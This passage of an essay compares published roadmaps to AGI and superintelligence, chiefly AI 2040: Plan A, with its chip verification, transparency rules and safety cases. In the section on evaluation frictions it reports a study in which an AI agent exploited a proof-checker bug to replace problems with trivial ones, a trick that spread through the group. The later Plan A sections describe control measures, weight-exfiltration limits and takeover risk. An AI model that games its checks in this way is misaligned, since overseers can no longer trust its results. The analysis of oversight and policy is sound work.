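V is the agent's average score on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is useless as a practical test. Genewein and colleagues value it because it measures intelligence on a continuum with no natural stopping point at the human level.

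The first pathway along this continuum is scaling through larger models, more data and more computing power. Performance has followed fairly regular curves as these inputs grew, but nobody knows how long that will last or how it translates into new abilities. Brute force alone rarely works, and even chess programs needed ways to ignore most possible moves. Still, scaling might be enough without smarter individual systems, because millions of human-level AGIs running at high speed would already be a formidable workforce. If the cost of running a given system fell fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. That estimate assumes better chips and algorithms but no growth in investment.

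The second pathway is a paradigm shift. Today's developers train large neural networks on human data and then mostly stop changing them. Genewein and colleagues expect AGI to require at least some extensions of this approach, such as memory without fixed limits and the ability to keep learning after training. A true paradigm shift would go further, perhaps to chips that imitate neurons or to training that relies on rewards from the start. Such a shift is nearly impossible to forecast, but researchers would have most reason to look for one if scaling stalled, so a failure of the first pathway could speed up the second.

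Superintelligence could also emerge from a group. A research institute can solve problems that no single member understands, and a large collection of AGIs might do the same, either under central direction or by buying and selling services in a market. AGIs would have some advantages over human staff. For example, a chief executive who could talk to every employee at once would need few middle managers. But human groups gain a lot from specialisation, whereas AI teams today often consist of copies of one model with different instructions, and it is unclear how much more a thousand copies know than one.

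Genewein and colleagues include three processes in recursive improvement, the route that *AI 2027* takes. First, AI can improve the code and hardware of its successors, which resembles genetic evolution. Second, it can produce proofs, software and other material from which later systems learn, much as human cultures pass on knowledge. Third, groups of AIs can specialise and put the resources they save into further growth. Among humans, for example, even with a good library Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

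This pathway has the widest range of possible speeds. With ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months,

and on paper capability becomes infinite after two years. Something physical would intervene well before that, since experiments and chip factories take time. When it would intervene is the important question, and there is no historical case from which to estimate the answer.

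### Sorting the seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress and suggest what might overcome each one. The last column classifies each obstacle by the test from the first section, which is whether better technology or a human decision would remove it.

| Friction | What might overcome it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, data that AI generates, methods that need less data | Technical |
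| Demand for money, chips, energy and sites grows too fast | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, construction | Mixed |
| Neural networks prove insufficient | New methods | Technical |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers, more efficient experiments | Technical |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Learning by interaction, large groups of AIs | Technical |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman systems well enough | Tests that AI helps to create and mark | Technical |
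| Society deliberately slows AI down | Commercial pressure, international rivalry | Social |

Money matters more than this count suggests, but how much depends on the pathway. If progress comes only from scaling, investors could stop it by refusing to pay for the next tenfold increase in scale. If it comes mainly from better algorithms or from research done by AI, Genewein and colleagues think economics might slow it only slightly. Two people who agree on the facts about investment could therefore give it very different weight because they expect different pathways.

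The same goes for the rising difficulty of research. Economists have estimated that keeping chip performance on its historical trend takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, and they need salaries. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. But the extra AI researchers would add only thinking, and they would still have to wait for their experiments.

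The concern about new concepts is harder to test. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a language model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and gravitation. In the mathematical results Pachocki describes, AI settled open problems, so it can go beyond what people already know. But mathematicians had stated those problems using existing concepts, and deriving the idea of force from raw observations would be a different kind of achievement.

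Evaluation has already caused problems in practice. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers set up a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had had a way to punish it or to reach the experimenters. Part of the remedy for a technical friction may therefore be an institution made up of AI agents.

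Deliberate slowdown has only one row in the table, but the text discusses it more fully. Genewein and colleagues describe licences, compulsory evaluations and incident reports as requirements that a developer may have to meet before it can legally scale further. A serious accident, or even a credible near miss, could make the next large step politically or commercially impossible. They also present the case against a slowdown, which might delay medical and economic benefits, and call coordinated global governance "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target". They don't estimate how many years any of this could add.

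### The two companies' plans compared

| Sense | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Two of the three goals in the June plan concern growth and access | None in the cognitive framework; one or two of the seven frictions in *From AGI to ASI* |
| Timing | March 2028, with no alternative date for different social conditions | No target; growth in spending is one of three factors behind effective compute |
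| Gating | Proposes limits that developers would agree on, without naming the first | Describes possible legal gates but proposes none |
| Endpoint | AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work; the wider mission is that it benefits everyone | Human ability, then the ability of large groups of experts |

OpenAI gives social factors more weight in every row except timing, where neither company offers much. But these factors appear mostly in its aims and proposals. The June plan would still leave OpenAI free to build its automated researcher if no developer signed up to a perplexity limit and no country helped to found an international organisation. Google DeepMind's account is more a description of the conditions a developer might meet on the way to artificial general intelligence, and it includes public opposition among them.

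That treatment is easier to understand from a developer's position. *From AGI to ASI* lists rivalry between countries in the column of things that could overcome a slowdown, as simulated data could overcome a shortage of text. A legislator might reverse the two and list rivalry as the obstacle. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a slower pace could give societies time to adapt, so readers shouldn't make too much of the layout.

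OpenAI has more obvious commercial interests in its plan. A company that sells AI benefits if everyone on Earth has a personal AGI, and setting a date for an automated researcher gives investors a reason to fund the company. Shared limits also affect competitors unequally. A cap on pretraining would do little to a company whose strength is reinforcement learning, and Kaplan, who opposes relying on such a cap, works for a rival. The timing also invites suspicion. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for legal limits hours before OpenAI's statement, and that both came less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market.

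But self-interest doesn't fully explain the companies' actions. OpenAI gave competitors useful information when it published its perplexity scores, and it lost time by pausing in September. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Companies can sincerely want a slower race and also prefer the version that suits them, which is a good reason for an outside party to check the measurements. OpenAI and Microsoft accepted this principle in 2025, when they let an independent panel make the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The perplexity proposal has no such panel yet.

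## AI 2040: Plan A, a roadmap paced by international agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, starts from the race that *AI 2027* predicted and proposes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Most of the steps on this roadmap are government decisions, and much of the technical work is meant to let each government check that the other is complying with the deal.

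### The deal

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) summarises the winner's five broad options. America can make a deal with China (Plan A), sabotage rival projects to gain time (Plan B), use up its lead by proceeding cautiously (Plan C), race (Plan D) or shut down AI development (Plan S). The president chooses the deal. Astral Codex Ten explains that China accepts partly because it shares America's fears, and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

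Kokotajlo sums up the deal in four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026:

- Buy time by banning an intelligence explosion, so that AI improves at roughly its historical pace.
- Publish almost all frontier research.
- Let other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on the best AI.
- Make progress reversible, in case the deal collapses.

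The last principle is there because chips would keep accumulating during a slowdown. If the deal failed after several years, the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, and a new race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Plan A therefore provides a way to destroy data centres built after the deal. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's, or build its new ones in a third country, where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war. In Kokotajlo's example, America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics Zvi quotes, couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is a soft target. Zvi didn't consider this an especially hard part of the problem if the economics worked, but that seems optimistic about how people living near the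 data centres would react.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, gives the opening sequence. Both countries declare their computing power, the whole world stops training new models, and training resumes once the negotiators have agreed on common rules. The halt lasts about six months in 2029.

### Finding and watching the chips

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. New chips are easy to control because only a few companies can design or manufacture them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of all AI chips. Each country would move its chips to licensed sites, which the other's auditors could inspect.

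Auditors also have to know what the chips are doing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. Network taps copy the data passing between machines, and inspectors then repeat some of the declared work on computers they trust and compare the results. As an invented example, suppose a company declares that a building only ran chatbots last night, but 1% of the declared work is false. Inspectors who repeat 500 randomly chosen pieces would miss every false one with a probability of

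0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

So they could catch quite small frauds without repeating everything, provided that the taps see all the traffic and nobody has tampered with them.

The equipment also has to match the rules. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two examples of claims an inspector might need to check: that a company's internal research uses a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo, which builds such tools, wants governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

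The technology would take one or two years to prepare, so work must start by 2028 for a deal in 2029. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also considers verification workable for some agreements, but expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Plan A concentrates on data centres, where the prospects for verification are better.

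The missing 1.5% of chips limits how long the slowdown can last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms will also make dangerous training possible on smaller and smaller machines, and treaties tend to weaken over time. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two instead of waiting as long as possible.

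### What companies must publish

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. Unlike most such deals, it also opens the research to the public. Gold reports in *First look* that Kokotajlo told Axios AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides data centres into two types. Inference data centres run finished models for customers, whose conversations can mostly stay private. Research data centres train new models, and almost everything that happens in them is recorded, including code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning. Model weights, some training data and a few other details stay hidden from everyone. Outsiders can buy computing time in the research data centres, run experiments on half-trained models and ask an AI to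 search the records.

A cap of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the model's weights. At that rate about 32 terabytes could leave in a year, so a thief with the whole channel could take a ten-terabyte model in under four months. Astral Codex Ten writes that copying out a model would take decades, but this is true only if the weights occupy several hundred terabytes or other people's requests fill most of the channel.

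The group compared four policies and made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects.

| Policy | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors and researchers inside a secure area; the public reads edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | People who may not leave or communicate with the outside | 14% |
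| Shutdown of large-scale research | Nobody, since there is none | No estimate |

Kokotajlo's group chose the policy that leaks the most information because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. If only the companies understand their newest systems, officials have to take advice from the people they are supposed to regulate. Publication also changes research incentives. Many researchers find it useful that today's models reason in readable text, but each company has a reason to try a faster, unreadable method before its rivals do. If rivals could copy the method immediately, the company would lose readability and gain no advantage.

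Publication could also undermine the limits on chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments had the algorithm, each could run it secretly and the deal would be no more stable. The plan's defenders pointed out that it already slows algorithmic research, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also noted that most algorithmic progress so far has depended on large amounts of computing power. This last point matters most, because if it stops being true, inspectors could know the location of 98.5% of the world's AI chips and still miss the hardware running a superhuman AI.

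### What each step requires

Once training resumes, the same companies as before build the models, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Developers must support each step with a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to build or use.

| Step | Time in the story | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Resume training | After the halt in 2029 | Both governments can see how the other's chips are being used |
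| Raise the ceiling | Early 2030s | Both governments accept the risks of the next level |
| Use AI as capable as top human experts | Mid-2030s | The AI could not escape or do great harm even if it tried |
| Give AI final control over matters such as nuclear weapons | Around 2040 | The AI is fully aligned |
| Build superintelligence | 2040 or later | An alignment method works for superintelligence too |

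The safety case for expert-level AI depends mainly on control, meaning precautions that work even if the AI has bad intentions. Guards search people leaving the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and human monitors investigate what they find. Security teams test the defences with AIs that pretend to be misaligned. Under these precautions, huge numbers of expert-level AIs spend several years on alignment research, first to produce AIs that researchers can trust and then, ideally, a new kind of system whose safety they can prove. The fourth step requires real alignment because no guard can contain an AI that controls the nuclear arsenal. Even then, elected politicians and other human leaders would make everyday policy.

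Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic in Zvi's collection, asked what researchers could have learned during a pause in 2023 about making a 2026 model safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, answered that they recommend scaling up quickly to expert-level AI and pausing only then, when the AI could do much of the safety research itself. But the plan then depends on research by systems whose honesty is in question. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a full shutdown, expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers and press ahead. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. Kokotajlo himself puts the risk of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead.

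The table also leaves out who decides. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real decision procedures and so is only half of a deal. Suppose American officials accept a safety case and Chinese officials reject it. If either country can veto, the one that is behind can keep the ceiling low until it catches up, but if either can proceed alone, the ceiling restrains neither. The transparency plan lists many such decisions, including which algorithms to ban and when a risk is worth taking. Publishing the evidence should improve these decisions, but it won't settle a dispute between governments that interpret the evidence differently.

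### Explosive growth during a slowdown

Plan A slows improvements in the best AI but lets people use existing AI much more widely. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33. The world's governments then limit growth to roughly one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for chips and robots. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

Kokotajlo's explanation is that expert-level AI acts like a second workforce that grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots. The effect comes suddenly because AI starts as a small share of total labour. If AI does as much work as 1% of the human workforce and doubles every year, total labour grows by only 1% in the first year. AI matches the human workforce after 6.6 years, and total labour grows by 50% in the year after that. Annual growth then approaches 100%. The calculation assumes that AI can do nearly every job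 and that energy, raw materials and buildings keep up.

For comparison, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute modelled an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth then reaches 15% a year, fast enough to double the economy in about five years. Plan A's economy doubles in one year, even after governments have slowed it down.

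These numbers imply very fast diffusion. For only 8% of Americans to have jobs, nearly every employer must replace its staff within a few years of the arrival of expert-level AI, and the law must let AI work as doctors, teachers and judges. People barely slow AI's spread through the labour market, even though elsewhere in Plan A governments can stop a technology that companies badly want to build. Kokotajlo does expect social change to lag behind, since humans will still think at their normal speed.

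Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan before publication, thought its economic growth was too fast. Zvi considers this the strongest critique of the scenario, but agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth would hardly affect the recommendations. That is true of chip inspections and safety cases, but less so of public support, which the plan secures partly with a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. At 15% growth, the government would have far less to hand out, although more people would still have wages.

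Fast growth creates a further problem for the deal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's relative size would increase by a factor of

(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

in ten years, which would give China good reason to abandon the agreement. Plan A therefore also restricts the fastest industries to zones that all parties monitor. The cap on growth and these zones are social gates on diffusion, which none of the earlier roadmaps includes.

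### Whether governments would agree

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that fearing the same danger doesn't settle whether the United States or China should be stronger. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that preserved America's lead would look like containment to Beijing. The ability to verify compliance doesn't give the two countries a deal they both want.

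Zvi replies that many agreements look impossible until someone signs them, and that both countries would have much to gain. Kokotajlo gives the leading country a more specific motive. In interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that nuclear weapons almost never threaten their owner, whereas an advanced AI might well turn on its makers or let a president become a dictator. The American government would then have reasons to slow down even if China did not exist. His preferred precedent is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project, though those governments had an enemy whose existence nobody disputed.

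The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that the aim was careful analysis, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into something persuasive. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan overlooked a more likely response, the American government taking over the AI companies. If voters dislike those companies and candidates compete to offer the boldest policy, nationalisation is easier to explain as a campaign promise than a treaty with China.

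Others would object to the deal even if governments signed it. The technology writer Ramez Naam called the controls on computing "profoundly authoritarian", although he accepted that they were well meant. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought that each side's view made sense given how fast it expects AI to advance. He suggested agreeing now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. People who expect no such crisis would lose little by agreeing. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour such an agreement, since developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

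### Starting at home

On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after Plan A appeared, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify a speed. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules that America could adopt without waiting for China. Kokotajlo had also come to favour America acting first, the reverse of the order in Plan A.

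The simplest option in "AI 2040: Plan A" is a temporary pause, during which companies may use their chips only to serve customers. The next option would require each company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for building stronger models.

| Use of chips | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
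| Serving customers | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety research | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Building stronger models | 450,000 | 50,000 |

The company has 40% more computing power to sell, but only a ninth as much for building stronger models. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research will accidentally help capabilities as much as another 5% would. The effective figure is then 100,000 chips, a reduction of 4.5 times. If the company doubles its total number of chips every year, its work on stronger models regains the original 450,000 after

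log₂ 4.5 ≈ 2.2 years.

A fixed percentage therefore delays progress without gating it. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages, which could turn the delay into a gate. They also acknowledge that fixed percentages delay progress most early on, when AI is less capable, although extra time would be more valuable later.

Auditors inside the companies would check how the chips are used. For work done under the safety quota, they would check that the company had published it, so they wouldn't have to decide whether an experiment counts as safety research, which is often unclear. A company that hid capability research in the quota would fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise a friendly customer could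 use its share of the chips to produce training data for the company's next model.

A third option allows AI models to do AI research only if they finished training at least nine months earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, that a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. His outline for legislation also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

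The length of the wait would matter a lot in the *AI 2027* scenario, where Agent-3 appears in March 2027 and does much of the research that produces Agent-4 by September. Amodei's 90-day wait would let Agent-3 start in June, while the nine-month rule would delay it until December. The shorter wait would give evaluators time to find problems but might postpone Agent-4 by only a few months. This is probably what Amodei intends, since he opposes a general pause. Both proposals would be law, unlike OpenAI's voluntary perplexity limits.

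In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. Fixed shares would also preserve large companies' lead, because a company with a million chips would keep 50,000 for stronger models and one with 100,000 would keep only 5,000. But Lifland and colleagues address the danger that companies or officials will abuse the rules, noting that a chip quota treats every frontier company alike and makes corruption relatively easy to spot, whereas a regulator who relies on judgments about risk could favour some firms or punish others.

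Despite this danger, their preferred rule is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. As an illustration, Lifland and colleagues suppose that racing carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, that good regulation could reduce it to about 40%, and that three companies may each incur roughly 1% a month. If the risks are independent, 18 months at that limit give

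1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

But Lifland and colleagues estimate that the most dangerous phase would last 18 months at full speed, and pacing is meant to lengthen it. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so a longer slowdown needs a stricter monthly limit. They admit that even 1% is enormously high compared with the limits for aircraft, and that companies might struggle to meet it.

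They respond to the fear that China would win by arguing that America leads by perhaps four to eight months and that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if America stopped, and America could resume at full speed if Chinese dominance became imminent. Domestic rules can therefore gain about a year, while an international agreement might gain decades. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, but neither his group's rules nor Amodei's are law.

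### A roadmap made of gates

Plan A gives social factors more weight than any of the earlier cases do. They receive most of the coverage, and government action moves the date of superintelligence by ten years. The endpoint is still a technical achievement, although who controls it also matters in the plan. Plan A differs most in its gating, because governments must agree before every major step. Without their agreement, superintelligence does not arrive as long as the deal holds, whereas in *AI 2027* it arrives regardless of how the committee votes.

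The roadmap's high scores for the weight it gives social and technical factors don't make it accurate. The AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027* against events, but grading Plan A that way would make little sense because it is a recommendation. If there is no deal in 2029, a disaster afterwards might be evidence that the advice was good. The plan's claims about what would happen if governments followed it are hard to check unless they do.

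Some parts of the plan can still be tested. Engineers can check whether the inspection equipment works, and security experts can challenge the estimate that 98.5% of chips are traceable. Companies and the government could try a safety quota of 5–20% now, as Lifland and colleagues recommend. Ngo complained that readers can't easily tell which events the group hopes for and which it included for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates them.

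## Two academic studies that count social factors as part of the path

These two studies both count social factors as part of the path to AGI, but they use "pathway" differently. In *Pathways to AGI*, published by the University of Salford in May 2026, Fletcher and Khan treat a pathway as a chain of causes. They reconstruct the decisions that made today's chatbots dominant, and argue that investors and managers have been choosing the direction of AI for years, whereas *Plan A* asks governments to start choosing its pace. In *Navigating artificial general intelligence development*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Raman and colleagues sort academic publications about AGI into themes, and a pathway is a group of similar papers.

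### Working backwards from a success

Fletcher and Khan call their method critical pathway analysis. It has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that has already happened, such as the success of general-purpose chatbots.
2. Ask what made it possible, then what made that possible, and record each link as "A enables B".
3. Weight each event or decision by its past and present influence.
4. Mark the decision points, where a small change had large effects, and the dead ends, where another route stopped.

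Gruetzemacher and Paradice also proposed that experts work backwards, but from an AGI that nobody had built. With a real product, historians can check the links against contracts, announcements and staff records. The drawback is that a popular chatbot isn't AGI, and the path that led to it may not lead to AGI.

Fletcher and Khan avoid looking only at technology by using STEEPLE, a business-planning checklist that covers social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal and ethical factors. Copyright lawsuits are a legal factor because they change what data can be used to train AI. Insurers' refusal to cover losses caused by AI is an economic factor that may slow its use in hospitals or government offices. Six of the seven headings are not technological, but the checklist sets that proportion, so it isn't evidence of how much influence social factors had.

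Starting from successes also creates a bias. If ten laboratories had rich founders and a paid product, and nine failed, working backwards from the tenth would make both features look decisive. The dead ends only partly correct for this, because most are choices that the successful companies rejected rather than companies that failed.

### From donations to a paid interface

OpenAI's early history is the clearest example of such a chain. In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI named nine people and organisations that had together committed $1 billion, and expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. According to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), the laboratory at first thought that good ideas mattered more than big computers. It received $137 million in cash donations and at least $100 million in computing credits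 and discounts. It then concluded that the best AI would need more and more computing power, and in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, of which the cash, credits and discounts together came to roughly 2.4%.

In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). An investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Fortune (2019) reported that in October Sam Altman still expected to need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised.

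OpenAI had not planned the next link. When it set up the company, it intended to work on technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. Fifteen months after setting up the company, it launched its first product, an API that let approved customers use GPT-3. It later said that it had to show its technology could earn revenue before AGI to raise more capital. In *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: sales would help pay for research, few small organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

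Larger models worked better, so OpenAI needed billions of dollars. It created a for-profit company to raise the money, and Microsoft invested. OpenAI then had to show revenue, so it sold access to GPT-3. Every step after the first depended on people's decisions, but the first was a technical finding. If making models larger had stopped improving them in 2018, OpenAI would have had much less reason to restructure.

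### What the record supports

Fletcher and Khan distinguish "nodes" and "evidence anchors", which rest on documents, from hypotheses, which they offer as questions to test. The 2019 company and the API are nodes. One hypothesis is that early funding made it normal for OpenAI to move from open research to controlled access. Two others are that customers who built on the API would find it expensive to leave, and that safety work also protects a company commercially by justifying closed models.

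Fletcher and Khan mostly drop these labels when they turn to the individual companies. They write, for instance, that OpenAI's founding arrangement fixed what followed, and they link its first donors to the expectations of venture capital. But donors to a non-profit can't earn a return, and the founding mission explicitly excluded the need to make one. The documents fit a change of direction in 2019 better than a course set in 2015. However, most of them come from OpenAI, which wrote the 2024 account to justify another restructuring, so that account's emphasis on necessity deserves some suspicion.

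Fletcher and Khan also describe the API as a commercial decision that OpenAI presented as a safety decision. Press coverage at the time did focus on danger, but OpenAI listed money first among its own reasons. Fletcher and Khan call every later open-weight model "effectively a response" to the API. This fits EleutherAI, which tried to replicate GPT-3, but seems too strong as a general rule. In a comment to the NTIA, an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had itself published the weights of GPT-2 after a gradual release in which it observed no significant misuse.

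### Five companies and their missed routes

Fletcher and Khan repeat the exercise for four other companies. The middle column gives a decision that they treat as pivotal in each history.

| Company | Pivotal decision | A route they think it missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selling access to GPT-3 | A research consortium around GPT-3, or a protected alignment team |
| Anthropic | Taking up to $8 billion from Amazon | Turning its method of training models on written principles into an industry standard |
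| Google | Not releasing its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 | Letting researchers use LaMDA while Google developed rules for it |
| xAI | Building on the audience of X, the social network Elon Musk already owned | Publishing its Grok-1 model together with research on how it fails |
| Microsoft | Investing $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 | A frontier research programme of its own |

Google's history is the best evidence that social decisions matter. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google had a working conversational system, LaMDA, which it held back because of concerns about safety and its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which uses the same basic design, in November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months. Google had the technology and the money, so a lack of either doesn't explain why it waited. However, releasing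 LaMDA earlier would have changed when people used chatbots, and would have made AI more capable only indirectly, through competition and investment.

The missed routes are harder to assess because nobody can observe them. Fletcher and Khan suggest that Anthropic would probably not exist if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, but by their own dates, Anthropic's founders had already established it that February. They also think that open collaboration between institutions was probably the fastest route to something close to AGI. OpenAI's finances make this view harder to defend. A consortium that gave GPT-3 away would have needed another way to pay for the model's successors, and OpenAI had raised only a small fraction of the necessary money from donors. Governments could have paid, but Fletcher and Khan would need to show that some government was willing.

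Fletcher and Khan also suspect that ChatGPT's success slowed work towards AGI by tying OpenAI to consumers, regulators and lawsuits. As evidence that language models lacked general ability, they cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles on which models that reason step by step had scored in single digits. Later commercial models have scored far higher on it. The commercial route has clearly not stalled where they thought it had, though a different route might have been faster still.

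### Sixty people and forty organisations

Fletcher and Khan also map the movements of about 60 prominent people between some 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre. Many of OpenAI's early researchers came from Google Brain, and its former staff founded Anthropic and later Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic's founders left partly because they wanted a more cautious approach, but their success added a strong competitor to the race. In January 2026 three researchers returned together from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI, which suggests that chips and money can attract people as strongly as ideas do.

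The Salford researchers first hypothesise that this small labour market makes companies build similar systems. After drawing the network, they treat it as confirmation that the field is too insular and explores too few designs. The network does show that people move between employers, but companies might also build similar systems because their researchers read the same papers, or because one design works best. A person's node also grows with each new connection, so someone who has worked at four laboratories looks more important than someone who stayed at one and made a major discovery.

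All five companies are American. Chinese developers would make a useful comparison, since they have built strong models with different investors and laws, and less movement of staff to and from OpenAI. If their designs were still similar, the labour market would be a less convincing explanation.

### Could someone else reproduce the weights?

In project management, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Each task has a duration, so two planners with the same figures will find the same path. Fletcher and Khan give their events no durations. They say they weight events by influence and then calculate the critical paths, but their description of the method includes no scale, formula or scoring rule.

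Suppose two researchers score events from 1 to 5 and add up the scores along each of two routes to ChatGPT.

| Route | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Donations → for-profit company → API | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 |
| Transformer → larger models → GPT-3 | 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 | 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 |

They disagree about whether the critical path is social or technical because they disagree about one event, the API. The choice to add the scores also matters, because multiplying them would penalize a route with one weak link much more heavily. Fletcher and Khan supply separate files with the company maps and the staff network, so other researchers can check whether an event happened and whether they agree with a link. To reproduce the weights, those researchers would also need the rule that produced them.

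### An endpoint that includes institutions

Fletcher and Khan favour "artificial multiple intelligences", a combination of models, tools, human oversight and organisations that works reliably in the real world. They reject the idea that a single model becomes AGI when it passes some threshold. The combined system must act coherently over long periods, transfer its skills to new areas, be safe and accountable, remain economically and environmentally sustainable, and keep the public's trust. The last three requirements are at least partly social. The same system could meet them in a country where people can appeal against its decisions and fail them in one where they can't. Google DeepMind left deployment out of its levels of AGI to avoid this result.

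To judge whether such a system could last, Fletcher and Khan use the viable system model of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist. Beer held that anything able to survive in changing surroundings needs five functions:

1. Operations do the actual work.
2. Coordination keeps the operating units from getting in each other's way.
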